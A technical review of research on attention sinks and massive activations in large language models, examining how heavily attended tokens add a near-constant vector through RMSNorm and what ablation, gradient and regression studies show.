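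A coincidence in one model wouldn't prove much. But the tokens that carry massive activations differ between models, and Sun and colleagues sorted the models into three groups:

| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
|---|---|
| First token only | LLaMA2-13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| First token and first full stop or line break | LLaMA2-7B and its chat version |
| First token, punctuation marks and some words such as "and" or "of" | LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

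In the models whose attention was plotted, attention concentrates on the tokens that have massive activations. For example, in a copyright notice, LLaMA2-70B has massive activations on the first word and on a digit "2", and both tokens receive high attention scores. A digit in the middle of a sentence is an unlikely attention sink, so this is good evidence that massive activations and high attention occur together in these models.

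Sun and colleagues also say that massive activations cause the concentration. Later work disputes this. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* reports that sinks can return in a model with suppressed massive activations if one also removes the sink token's value vector. The cause matters little for the split, which only needs $C$ to contain the tokens that receive the weight.

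The token types matter more because they determine how much a constancy test can show. In LLaMA2-13B, $C$ has one member, which fixes the direction of the concentrated part within a text. In LLaMA2-7B, $C$ has two members if the text contains a full stop or line break, so this model is a harder test than LLaMA2-13B. Mixtral would be harder still because its $C$ can have many members, though in inputs of 4,096 tokens most of them come early. Sun and colleagues plotted the split only for LLaMA2-7B.

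### The two-sentence prompt

The main demonstration uses the input "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", and $C$ consists of "Summer" and the first full stop. Sun and colleagues plotted the value updates from $C$, those from the other tokens, and the full attention output. The updates from $C$ are nearly identical across tokens. Sun and colleagues concluded that these updates work as additive bias terms, although the architecture does not impose them.

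"Winter" and "cold" have different queries, so they could have divided their attention weight between the two sinks differently, or given both sinks little weight. The plot doesn't show whether the positions divide their weight similarly or whether the two sinks have similar value vectors.

The paper's appendix also has plots for four more prompts, which help show whether the vector is the same in other texts. Three consist of a question, a line break and a short sentence, such as "Will it snow?" followed by "Check the forecast." The fourth is "I am doing well. Thank you for asking." Sun and colleagues plotted the concentrated part at layers 3 (the first that can read massive activations), 15 (a middle layer) and 30 (near the end). They showed only the later half of each prompt, after both members of $C$ had appeared. Within each layer, the vectors look very similar across the four prompts.

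This evidence is stronger because Sun and colleagues left out the start marker, which would have given every text the same first token. The first tokens were "Are", "Will", "Did" and "I", and the second member of $C$ was a line break in three prompts and a full stop in the fourth. If these tokens still passed on much of their own meaning at layer 3, the vectors should have differed.

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* that most models are meant to be run with the marker, so the experiments, which leave it out, don't match normal use. Sun and colleagues found that adding the marker leaves the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B in the same entries of the vector and on the same kinds of token. In Mixtral, some of them moved to the marker. They checked only the activations, not the value updates.

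### What a plot can hide

The evidence for a constant concentrated part is weak. Sun and colleagues gave no summary statistic, such as a cosine or a share of variance like $R$. They judged similarity by eye from plots of long vectors, where the largest entries are clear but the rest are hard to see. A concentrated part that grew and shrank by a tenth could easily look constant.

The prompts were also very short. Each has only about four or five tokens after the second member of $C$, so the appendix compares fewer than twenty-five positions in all. Prompts this short also can't show whether the sinks keep their share of the weight in longer texts, where there are more tokens to attend to. Sun and colleagues' attention plots suggest a wide gap between the scores of the sinks and other tokens, but those plots also come from short inputs.

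The vectors for the concentrated part looked alike across five prompts with different openings. They would not have if the first word's meaning dominated that part, or if each query drew a very different mixture from the two sinks. This suggests that in short texts, once both sinks are present, LLaMA2-7B adds roughly the same vector at each position of a given layer, though the plots can't show how close the match is.

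### Fixing the massive activations

The experiments on massive activations are more rigorous. Sun and colleagues measured how much the values vary across the 100 RedPajama sequences. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation has a mean of 2,556.8 and a standard deviation of 141.0, and the second largest has a mean of −1,507.0 and a standard deviation of 83.0. Both standard deviations are about 5.5% of the mean's magnitude. In LLaMA2-13B, the figure is only about 1%, with values of −1,277.5 ± 14.6 and −787.8 ± 8.0. By contrast, an activation of median size in LLaMA2-7B has a standard deviation of 0.3, which is larger than its mean of 0.2.

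These values are constant only relative to their size. A deviation of 141 is about 700 times the magnitude of a typical activation, and a later block could in principle extract information from it. To test whether the variation matters, Sun and colleagues set the massive activations either to zero or to their means over the RedPajama sequences, then ran the remaining layers. They intervened once per run, in the hidden state where massive activations first appear, which is the output of layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B and of layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B.

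They measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles (WikiText), web pages (C4) and old books (PG-19), along with average accuracy on five tests of reading and reasoning:

| Model | Test | Original | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | WikiText perplexity | 5.47 | infinite | 5.47 |
| LLaMA2-7B | C4 perplexity | 7.85 | infinite | 7.86 |
| LLaMA2-7B | PG-19 perplexity | 8.57 | infinite | 8.59 |
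| LLaMA2-7B | Mean accuracy | 68.95% | 36.75% | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | WikiText perplexity | 4.88 | 5,729 | 4.88 |
| LLaMA2-13B | C4 perplexity | 7.22 | 5,526 | 7.22 |
| LLaMA2-13B | PG-19 perplexity | 7.16 | 4,759 | 7.16 |
| LLaMA2-13B | Mean accuracy | 71.94% | 37.50% | 71.92% |

Setting at most four massive activations to zero stops LLaMA2-7B from working as a language model. Both models score slightly below the 40% or so expected from guessing, given that three of the five tests offer two answers and the other two usually offer four. As a control, Sun and colleagues set an equal number of median-sized activations to zero, which did no harm. Replacing the massive activations with their means did almost no harm, even though the means came from different text than the tests.

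The infinite perplexities probably come from numerical overflow. When Owen and colleagues repeated the experiment on LLaMA2-7B without a start marker, WikiText perplexity rose from 5.12 to about 8,100, which is finite but still leaves the model unusable.

Owen and colleagues also raised problems with the original mean replacement. According to them, its code took the token positions from a single sentence, the one about summer and winter, although the first full stop comes at a different place in almost every text. The massive activations on the first token also differ greatly in scale from those on later tokens, so one mean can't represent both. They therefore located the massive activations in 100 samples and computed separate means for first and later tokens. Perplexity on WikiText again stayed at 5.12, which supports the original result despite a flaw that might have undermined it, at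 least for the second token.

These models therefore need their massive activations, but not the exact values from each text. This is what one would expect of a bias, which a network may depend on heavily even though its value is the same for every input.

### From hidden states to the attention output

This result doesn't necessarily apply to the concentrated part, because the interventions changed the hidden states from which the model computes that part. Changing a token's hidden state changes its value vector, but also its key, its query and the input to its feed-forward blocks. The change to the key also changes the attention weights at every later position.

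The collapse after setting massive activations to zero could therefore have several causes. The model may have lost a constant vector that later blocks need. Or attention weight may have moved from the sinks to ordinary tokens, adding too much of their content to every position. The second possibility is serious because when Xiao and colleagues dropped the first tokens from the memory of LLaMA2-13B, perplexity on a book rose to 5,158, close to the 4,759 that Sun and colleagues report for books after zeroing the massive activations. The match may be accidental, since the set-ups differ, but both remove the model's sinks. Removing the concentrated part while leaving the attention weights unchanged would test the bias interpretation directly.

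Mean replacement has a different limit, because it sets only two of the 4,096 entries in each affected token's hidden state to fixed mean values. Any information about the text in the other 4,094 entries remains. The unchanged perplexity therefore shows that the model makes little use of variation in the massive activations, but not whether it uses variation in the sink tokens' whole contribution.

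### The bias interpretation

Sun and colleagues use "bias" for internal states that don't depend on the input. They describe massive activations as fixed but important biases of the model, and the value updates from $C$ as an implicit bias in attention. In their account, the model uses massive activations to draw attention to a few tokens, then uses those tokens to add a constant vector everywhere. Their GPT-2 experiment supports this, since massive activations disappeared when they trained the model with an explicit attention bias. They also extended the interpretation to image models, including the extra "register" tokens that some of those models have.

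They also suggest why the model would keep its biases in these tokens. Every text has a first token, and it is the only one that all positions can attend to. Full stops and line breaks carry little meaning, so overwriting them with a constant loses little information. The massive activations appear only after one or more layers, perhaps because the model first needs to process the meaning of these tokens and pass it on to other positions.

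Sun and colleagues offer these ideas as possibilities and didn't test them. The first is the most convincing because it follows from the causal mask. The second fits LLaMA2-7B well but doesn't hold everywhere. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in Falcon-7B and two Gemma 3 models on words like "polished" and "cold", which carry meaning. Even in LLaMA2-7B, the first token of the main demonstration is "Summer", the topic of the sentence. The third idea would explain how the model can overwrite that token without losing the topic. One could test this idea by blocking attention to "Summer" in the first two layers and checking whether the model can still identify the topic.

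### Who measured it again

Later papers repeat the finding more often than they test it. Owen and colleagues describe the equation and the near-identical value updates as prior work, and their own experiments study the activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) write that massive activations induce near-constant hidden representations that act as implicit parameters of the model. This claim concerns hidden states, so it supports the bias interpretation only indirectly.

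Su and Yuan (2025), in *KVSink*, measured the concentrated part again while studying how to store keys and values at lower precision and how this affects attention sinks. For each head of LLaMA2-7B, they computed the average cosine similarity of the concentrated part across tokens. They found that the concentrated part was highly consistent wherever sinks emerge, and concluded that it represents an attention bias.

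Their measurement gives a statistic for each head, where Sun and colleagues had only plots. Their standard input is an MMLU prompt with sinks at tokens 0 and 14, the second of which is presumably the first full stop. Positions before token 14 have only one sink, so the cosine between any two of them is necessarily 1. The cosine between an earlier and a later position could be lower. For example, it would be 0.71 if the two sinks had perpendicular value vectors of equal length and the later position divided its weight evenly between them. A value near 1 across that boundary would therefore be informative. But an average over a long prompt mostly reflects pairs of later positions, so it could stay high even if the direction changed at token 14. Cosine also ignores length, so the result can't show whether the strength of the contribution is steady.

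The survey by Su and colleagues relies on both papers. It reprints the plot of the two-sentence prompt, describes the concentrated part as a constant bias added to every token's attention output, and cites the cosines from *KVSink* as strong evidence of stable, "input-independent" biases. It adds no new measurements, and it isn't an independent check on *KVSink*, since Zunhai Su is the first author of both. The cosines also don't show that the biases are input-independent, because they compare tokens within a prompt, not across prompts. The survey's only evidence for input independence is the five short prompts that Sun and colleagues plotted.

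## Why do heavily attended tokens contribute nearly the same vector each time?

In LLaMA2-7B, the concentrated part looked nearly the same whether the attention went to "Summer", "Will" or a full stop. The best-supported explanation is that this is a side effect of RMSNorm. An early layer writes two huge entries into the hidden state of each sink token, always in nearly the same ratio. When the next attention block normalizes that hidden state, all the other entries become negligible, so the value matrix receives almost the same vector in every text.

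### How two entries become huge

Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced massive activations to one or two early blocks, which they call step-up blocks. In LLaMA2-7B this is the feed-forward block of layer 2. The values that later blocks add to the same entries are typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller, so the huge values stay in the residual stream. In layer 31, another feed-forward block adds values of the opposite sign and cancels them.

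A feed-forward block in a Llama model multiplies two linear readings of its input, so its output can grow with the square of the input. For sink tokens, the output of the step-up block at a massive entry $k$ is approximately

$$x_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot \tilde h)^2$$

where $\tilde h$ is the token's normalized hidden state, $s$ is a fixed direction of length 1, and $\lambda_k$ is a number that depends only on the trained weights. The square makes the block very selective. A token whose hidden state has a cosine of 0.9 with $s$ gets 324 times as much as one with a cosine of 0.05. All the massive entries share nearly the same direction $s$, so the token affects them only through the common factor $(s \cdot \tilde h)^2$. Their ratio is a ratio of $\lambda$s, and it stays the same from text to text.

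The first token lines up with $s$ because of the causal mask. It can attend only to itself, with a weight of 1 in every head, so an attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text. In the trained model, this map turns it towards $s$. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each of LLaMA2-7B's 32,000 vocabulary items in first position, 31,887 of them (99.65%) developed massive activations. Most of the other 113 were rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed during training. The items that developed massive activations in first position rarely did so in later positions.

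Full stops and line breaks also contribute nearly the same vector each time, but for a different reason. In many heads in the early layers, each delimiter attends mostly to itself, whatever comes before it. It is therefore largely isolated from its context, much like the first token, and the same linear map then produces a nearly constant vector.

### What RMSNorm leaves over

The two largest activations that Sun and colleagues measured in a LLaMA2-7B hidden state had magnitudes of 2,622 and 1,547. Suppose that the token's other 4,094 entries all have the median magnitude of 0.2. The root mean square is then

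$$\sqrt{\frac{2622^2 + 1547^2 + 4094 \times 0.2^2}{4096}} \approx 47.6$$

Dividing by it turns the large entries into about 55 and 33, and each 0.2 into 0.004. In an ordinary token, where nothing dominates the root mean square, an entry of 0.2 would come out at roughly 0.7. The normalized vector always has length 64, the square root of 4,096, and here the 4,094 small entries together have a length of only about 0.3. Most of what distinguishes "Summer" from "Will" is in that remainder. (The learned gains then rescale each entry, but by the same amounts in every text.)

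The result barely depends on how large the massive activations are:

| Large entries before RMSNorm | Large entries after | An entry of 0.2 after |
|---|---|---|
| 2,622 and 1,547 | 55.1 and 32.5 | 0.0042 |
| 2,360 and 1,392 (both 10% smaller) | 55.1 and 32.5 | 0.0047 |
| 2,360 and 1,547 (only one 10% smaller) | 53.5 and 35.1 | 0.0045 |
| 802 and 477 | 55.0 and 32.7 | 0.0137 |

Scaling both entries together changes almost nothing, while changing only one turns the vector by about 3 degrees. So the ratio between them has to be steady. Measurements across 100 sequences suggest that it is, since both entries had a standard deviation of 5.5% of their mean, as expected if they rose and fell together.

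The last row of the table uses the third and fourth largest activations from the same hidden state. These presumably belong to the second sink token, because their ratio is 1.68, close to the 1.69 ratio of the largest pair. The second sink's massive activations are less than a third the size of the first's, but RMSNorm makes the two tokens almost identical.

Real hidden states are a little messier than this. The fifth largest activation was 157, and if it sits on the first token it becomes 3.3, which isn't negligible. A few entries also come to dominate only over the course of training. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) followed Pythia-410m, a small open model with public training checkpoints. The three largest entries of its sink token accounted for 55% of the squared length at step 16,000 and 99% when training ended at step 143,000.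 At 55%, the normalized vector could still carry a lot of information about the text.

Direct measurements in trained models agree with the calculation. In layer 3 of LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues found that both sink tokens normalize to a vector with two clearly non-zero entries. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that tokens with massive activations vary before the step-up block, but the cosines between them approach 1 after it. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B, which has no fixed start marker, using inputs from several tasks. Once massive activations had appeared, the first token's hidden state pointed in nearly the same direction for every input, so a fixed start marker can't be the whole explanation.

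### From the normalized vector to the value vector

A head computes the sink's value vector by multiplying the normalized vector by $W_V$. If only two entries matter, this picks out two rows of the matrix:

$$v_s \approx 55.1\, w_{2533} - 32.5\, w_{1415}$$

Here $w_i$ is row $i$ of $W_V$ with the gain included, and the signs are those of the activations. Both rows are trained parameters and both coefficients are nearly constant, so the sink's value vector is practically a parameter too. It can therefore act much like a value bias in a model that has none.

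Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose in *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* that the bias is the whole normalized vector, and that massive activations are only a step towards it. They ran LLaMA2-7B on 64 sequences of 512 tokens and measured the variance of each entry of the normalized vector across samples. It was about $10^{-4}$ for sink tokens and about 1 for ordinary tokens. The variance for sink tokens stayed that low in all 29 layers between the step-up block and the cancellation, then rose to the ordinary level in the last layer.

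The low variance mostly shows that normalization has shrunk the ordinary entries. If an ordinary entry has a standard deviation of 0.3 before normalization, dividing it by 47.6 gives a variance of about $4 \times 10^{-5}$, even if the entry changes completely from text to text. But the low variance does limit how much information about the text is left. A variance of $10^{-4}$ in each of 4,096 entries adds up to a typical deviation of length 0.64, or 1% of the vector's length.

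The hypothesis allows for several bias vectors per model, with each sink token matching one of them. Chen, Lee and colleagues found two in LLaMA2-7B and three in Mistral-7B. The two in LLaMA2-7B are nearly identical. In the two-sentence prompt, "Winter" and "cold" therefore don't need to divide their attention between "Summer" and the full stop in the same proportions, because both sinks have almost the same value vector. The plots alone didn't settle this. Mistral's three vectors share one dominant entry but differ visibly elsewhere, so the direction of its concentrated part can vary more as the attention proportions change.

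The sink's value vector could vary more, relative to its length, than its normalized vector does. Chen, Lee and colleagues broke $W_V$ down into directions ranked by how much the matrix stretches them. Ordinary tokens' vectors are spread over all of these directions, but the sink's vector lies almost entirely in those that the matrix shrinks nearly to zero, which is why sink values are short. The matrix could therefore shrink the constant part of the sink's vector much more than the remainder. If it shrank the constant part 50 times as much, a 1% variation before the matrix would become a 50% variation after it.

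The factor of 50 is only an illustration, but the variances above describe the vector before the value matrix, so they can't rule this out. Indirect evidence suggests that the remaining variation is harmless. A quantization method by the same authors (which stores a model's numbers at lower precision) replaces the sink tokens' keys and values with precomputed ones. At full precision, this replacement hardly affects LLaMA2-7B.

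### What keeps the attention weight on the sink

A constant value vector gives a constant contribution only if the concentrated weight $\alpha_t$ is also steady. The sink's key is nearly constant for the same reason as its value, and the trained matrices make it easy for queries to distinguish from other keys. The normalized vectors of sink tokens and ordinary tokens are roughly perpendicular before they are multiplied by the key matrix. Chen, Lee and colleagues found that the resulting keys have a cosine of about −0.55 with each other. Ordinary queries have a cosine of about 0.50 with the sink's key and −0.20 with ordinary keys. The 0.50 varies little between layers (standard deviation about 0.02).

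These are averages, and heads differ. Sun, Canziani and colleagues plotted one head with a sink and one without. In the head with the sink, ordinary queries lie closer to the sink token's key than to other keys. In the other head, they are about equally far from both. The sink token's value can be constant in both heads, but it gets much attention weight only in the head with the sink.

Llama models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which splits each query and key into pairs of entries and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair's contribution to the attention score therefore depends on the distance between the query and key tokens. RoPE doesn't rotate values, so it can change the strength of the sink's contribution but not the sink's value vector.

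Each LLaMA2-7B head has 64 RoPE pairs, and the fastest rotates by one radian per token. If the sink's score came from that pair, it could change sign within two tokens. Chen, Lee and colleagues found that two of a head's 128 entries supply about 75% of the positive part of the sink's score. In about 80% of cases, these two entries form a single RoPE pair, which tends to be among the slowest, around number 55 of 64.

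With RoPE's usual base of 10,000, pair 55 rotates by about 0.00037 radians per token. Over the 512 tokens of the test sequences it rotates by 11 degrees, and a query that starts out aligned with the sink's key keeps 98% of its score from that pair. Over LLaMA2-7B's full context of 4,096 tokens it rotates by 86 degrees, which would leave only 7%, so a slow pair alone doesn't guarantee a steady $\alpha_t$ in long texts. A head can avoid most of this loss if the query and key start about 43 degrees apart and rotate through alignment, which keeps the cosine at or above 0.73.

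Any feature that has to produce a high score at every distance would do best in a slow pair, whether or not the vector behind it is constant. The use of slow pairs therefore seems to be weaker evidence than Chen, Lee and colleagues suggest. They take it as strong support for their hypothesis, arguing that the model has learned to keep position from affecting the bias.

### Sinks without massive activations

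In fully trained models, massive activations appear to cause sinks. Shi and colleagues report that sinks appear in the layer right after massive activations do. Masking the entries of the attention input with the largest RMSNorm gains weakened the sinks somewhat and slightly improved a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, for example from 53.8% to 54.3% on MMLU. They conclude that sinks originate in the hidden states that carry massive activations.

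Training models from scratch produced different results. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, changing one design choice at a time. They counted sinks with the usual threshold of 0.3.

| Training set-up | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (normalize before each block) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
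| Extra RMSNorm on each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but normalizing only queries and keys on input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Loss computed only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The extra RMSNorm limits what a block can add to the residual stream, so no single block can write an entry in the thousands. Massive activations shrink sharply, but sinks stay about as common. DynamicTanh squashes each entry separately, so a large entry can't shrink the others, and the mechanism in the worked example can't work. The model with DynamicTanh has the most sinks of all and still uses the first token, but it must mark that token in some other way.

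The last row shows the reverse. When the training loss excludes short contexts, most sinks disappear, but the largest activation is ten times as large as in the standard model. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks and large activations occur together because of the standard design, which normalizes before each block and leaves the residual stream unbounded.

Sinks and very large activations still appeared together when the type of feed-forward block changed. Even a model with only attention blocks developed sinks in 73.9% of its heads, with a largest activation of 637. Training without weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, raised the largest activation to 12,275 but lowered the share of heads with a sink to 33.8%. This fits the worked example, where making entries larger has no further effect once they dominate the root mean square.

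But these experiments didn't measure value vectors, so they don't show that a sink without massive activations contributes a constant vector. Without two dominant entries, more of the first word's meaning could reach its value vector, so the concentrated part could differ between texts. A fixed start marker would prevent this by making the first token the same in every text.

### Why training would make the entries so large

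If forward computation depends so little on the size of massive activations, something else must explain why they grow into the thousands. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the answer in training. A model learns by passing gradients backwards from the loss, and attention weights carry gradients as well as values. If $g_t$ is the gradient at a head's output at position $t$, the gradient on token $s$'s value vector is

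$$\nabla_{v_s} \mathcal{L} = \sum_{t \ge s} p_{t,s}\, g_t$$

If 1,000 positions each give the sink a weight of 0.9, the sink collects 900 times a single position's gradient when the gradients all agree, and about 28 times when they are unrelated. Either way, one token receives a very large training signal. Researchers who call this effect a gradient sink measured the gradient at the normalized attention input of models including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average of the next 31 tokens.

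RMSNorm reduces this signal as it passes back to the residual stream. The size of the outgoing gradient is at most that of the incoming gradient times the largest gain, divided by the root mean square of the hidden state. With a root mean square of 47.6 instead of 0.3, this limit is about 160 times lower. On this account, massive activations protect training from the gradients that sinks receive, and the near-constant value vector is a by-product.

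If this account is right, massive activations should shrink when something else reduces the gradients. Chen, Lin and Yao tested this in models of 0.1 and 1 billion parameters using V-scale, a change to the value path that weakens the gradients flowing back through it. Massive activations clearly shrank, while sinks remained and became slightly stronger in several layers. V-scale also slightly shortens the attention output, which could have caused the shrinkage, so they trained a control that changes only the gradients and got the same result. This is the best evidence that massive activations respond to gradients and aren't there to attract attention.

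*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a compatible result for Pythia-410M, where adding a gate after attention reduced the largest activation from 17,536 to 378. The gate also weakened attention sinks and gradient sinks, so the experiment can't show which of the three causes the others.

McClendon and colleagues checked the link between gradient and size in a model of 51 million parameters. They removed large entries from the sink token one at a time and multiplied the gradient by the root mean square. The product stayed between 0.89 and 0.95, as it should if the two are inversely proportional. But removing even the largest entry changed the root mean square by only about 5%, so the product would have stayed in much the same range even if the gradient hadn't changed at all.

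In a more informative experiment, they made the sink's hidden state too large, by scaling up either its largest entry or its top 16 entries together, and then continued training. This removed 73% of the excess in the first case and 71% in the second. Training therefore seems to regulate the hidden state's overall size, regardless of which entries contribute to it.

The gradient account implies a minimum size but no maximum. McClendon and colleagues found that weight decay determines the peak, which was roughly proportional to the inverse square root of the decay coefficient. Which entries grow depends on chance. Three copies of Pythia-410m trained with different random seeds had no top-three entry in common. Entries 1415 and 2533 in LLaMA2-7B presumably also grew by chance, and retraining the model would probably give it a different constant.

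*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* gives a different reason for massive activations, based on how attention mixes information between tokens. Sinks reduce mixing among ordinary tokens by taking up their attention weight, but every position then takes in whatever the sink token contains. Massive activations keep the sink's own content out. This would explain why sinks return in a model with suppressed massive activations once the sink's value vector is removed, since no content is left to leak. It also gives a reason for the sink's vector to be constant, because a vector that is the same in every text can't carry the first word's meaning to all the others.

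The mixing and gradient accounts are compatible, since a large norm could serve both purposes, though they differ on whether constancy itself is useful. The control that changes only gradients favours the gradient account of the norm's size, but it doesn't test whether the model benefits from keeping the first word's content out of other positions.

### When every token is the same

The mechanism begins with the first token's isolation, so it should break down in a text where the first token isn't special. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* tests models on such texts, made by repeating a single token. Mistral models and LLaMA2-7B both lose their first-token sinks on them.

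The result follows from the attention equation. All positions start with the same embedding, so within a head they all have the same value vector $v$, and

$$\sum_{i \le t} p_{t,i}\, v = v$$

whatever the weights are. RoPE can change the weights but not the sum. Attention therefore adds the same vector at every position, the feed-forward block receives identical inputs, and the argument repeats in the next layer. Every copy goes through exactly what the first token goes through, including the step-up block, so every copy develops massive activations. Before RoPE all their keys are identical too, and none of them stands out as a sink. GPT-2 escapes this argument because it adds a different learned vector to the embedding at each position.

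When a sequence repeats a single token, that token can get massive activations at any position because it attends only to itself and its copies. In ordinary text, this happens only at the first position. The repeated sequence also shows that a head's output can be constant without an attention sink. The output is exactly the same at every position, although no small set of tokens receives most of the attention.

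## How large is the concentrated part, and how does it combine with the rest?

A sink's value vector is short, but its attention weight is large, so their product may not be negligible. The product's importance also depends on the dispersed part, where the value updates of many tokens partly cancel.

### Short vectors with large weights

Mudarisov and colleagues compared the length of the first token's value vector with the median length of the other value vectors in the same head. The median is a reasonable comparison because the other vectors have similar lengths within a head. They tested five models (LLaMA2-7B, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B) on Wikipedia and web text. The median ratio across heads was between 0.05 and 0.30, depending on the model. They describe the first token's vector as three to ten times shorter, though a ratio of 0.05 means twenty times shorter.

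In LLaMA3-8B, the first token also has a much shorter value vector than the average token, according to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, and Yoo and colleagues found the same for the sink in Qwen2.5-Omni. These are typical values, but some sinks have longer value vectors. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sink with a long value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions. Most of the sinks its hallucination detector relied on combined heavy attention with larger value vectors.

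A sink's value vector also points slightly away from those of other tokens. Mudarisov and colleagues found a median cosine of about −0.1 to −0.2 between them in all five models. Between the value vectors of two ordinary tokens, the median was about 0.1 in the LLaMA and Mistral models and 0.4 in the Gemma models. For Llama 3.1 8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone report about −0.2 between a sink and another token and 0.2 between two ordinary tokens. They measured the vectors after the output projection, which can change angles, while Mudarisov and colleagues measured them before it.

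These cosines determine how much the dispersed part shrinks through cancellation. If a head spreads its remaining weight evenly over $n$ tokens whose value vectors have length 1 and a mutual cosine of $\rho$, the mean of those vectors has length

$$\|u\| = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)\rho}$$

For large $n$ this is close to $\sqrt{\rho}$, which is 0.32 for a cosine of 0.1 and 0.63 for 0.4. If the sink's value vector has length $a$, the concentrated part has length $\alpha a$ and the dispersed part $(1-\alpha)\|u\|$. The two are equally long when $\alpha = \|u\|/(\|u\|+a)$:

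| Where the remaining weight goes | Length of the mean | Break-even weight, sink length 0.05 | Break-even weight, sink length 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 1 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Many tokens with cosine 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Many tokens with cosine 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.51 |

A head that gives its sink 95% of the weight gets about as much from the sink as from everything else, even if the sink's vector is twenty times shorter than the others. The head's whole output is short, but the sink supplies a good part of it. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* concludes that sinks store surplus attention without contributing to the value computation, but that is too strong for a head like this one.

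Mudarisov and colleagues also counted how often the sink is the largest single contributor. At each query position they found the token with the largest product of attention weight and value length, and recorded whether it was the first token, the current token or some other token. Each head then received the label that occurred most often. The first token won in this share of heads:

| Model | Heads where the first token wins most often |
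|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 20–24% |
| Gemma-2B | 32–35% |
| Mistral-7B | 41% |
| Gemma-7B | 51% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 60–61% |

The ranges cover the two collections of text. LLaMA2-7B has the lowest share, but the method probably understates it. The method treats only the first token as a sink, so it counts the first full stop, this model's second sink, as "other". That label also pools every remaining token, so it can rank first even if the sink contributes more than any one of them. But the sink can also rank first at a position where the other tokens together contribute far more.

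### Contribution weights

The contribution weights of Cunningham and Muça Cirone add direction to the weight-times-length measure of Kobayashi and colleagues. If $\tilde v_i$ is the value vector of token $i$ after the output projection, its contribution weight at position $t$ is

$$c_{t,i} = \frac{o_t \cdot (p_{t,i}\,\tilde v_i)}{\|o_t\|^2} = p_{t,i} \times \frac{\|\tilde v_i\|}{\|o_t\|} \times \cos(o_t, \tilde v_i)$$

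The three factors are the attention weight, the length of the value vector relative to the output, and the cosine between the value vector and the output. Like attention weights, contribution weights sum to 1 over the tokens, but a single contribution weight can be greater than 1, or negative if the token's value vector points against the output. The output $o_t$ can be that of one head or of the whole layer. For a whole layer, the contribution weights sum to 1 over all heads and tokens together.

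Take the earlier example of a head with a single sink whose value vector is (−0.4, 0.6), leaving out the projection:

| Position | Attention weight on the sink | Length of the concentrated part relative to the output | Contribution weight of the sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.27 | −0.10 |

The concentrated parts at positions 5 and 6 are nearly identical, but their contribution weights are 0.93 and 0.58 because the dispersed part is longer at position 6. Contribution weights therefore can't be used to test whether the concentrated part is constant, since even a true constant's weight would vary with the rest of the output.

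In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token receives 71% of the attention weight on average, but its average contribution weight is only 0.14, measured against the output of the whole layer. In the 1B model the figures are 63% and 0.24. The published table gives the same three figures for the 3B and 8B models, so one row may be a copying error. Cunningham and Muça Cirone write that accounting for direction lowers the first token's importance further than accounting for length alone. This is true for the 8B model, where the contribution weight falls from 0.159 to 0.142, but in the 1B model it rises from 0.147 to 0.243.

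These averages hide much of the detail because positive and negative contributions cancel. Measuring against the layer's output also gives more weight to heads whose output vectors have large norms, and these heads tend to attend to tokens other than the sink. A sink can therefore supply nearly all of the output of a head with a small output while contributing very little to the layer's total.

### What the regression explains

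To find out which factor matters most, Cunningham and Muça Cirone fitted straight lines to the contribution weights in Llama 3.1 8B, using one factor or the product of two as the predictor. They drew 5 million data points from 32 web texts of up to 512 tokens. The share of variance explained ($R^2$) was:

| Predictor | First token | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.079 | 0.449 |
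| Relative length | 0.027 | 0.000 |
| Cosine with the output | 0.518 | 0.028 |
| Weight × length | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Weight × cosine | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Length × cosine | 0.725 | 0.021 |

For the first token, attention weight alone explains 0.079 of the variance, while length and direction together explain 0.725. School mathematics problems gave nearly the same result (0.085 and 0.689). For later tokens the pattern reverses, and length and direction explain almost nothing unless the attention weight is included.

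The regression doesn't establish Cunningham and Muça Cirone's conclusion that the first token's contribution is independent of its attention weight. By definition, the contribution is proportional to the attention weight when the other two factors are held fixed. $R^2$ measures how much of the variation each factor accounts for, and a factor that barely varies accounts for little of it. If every head gave the first token a weight of exactly 0.9, the weight would explain none of the variation, yet halving it would greatly change the output.

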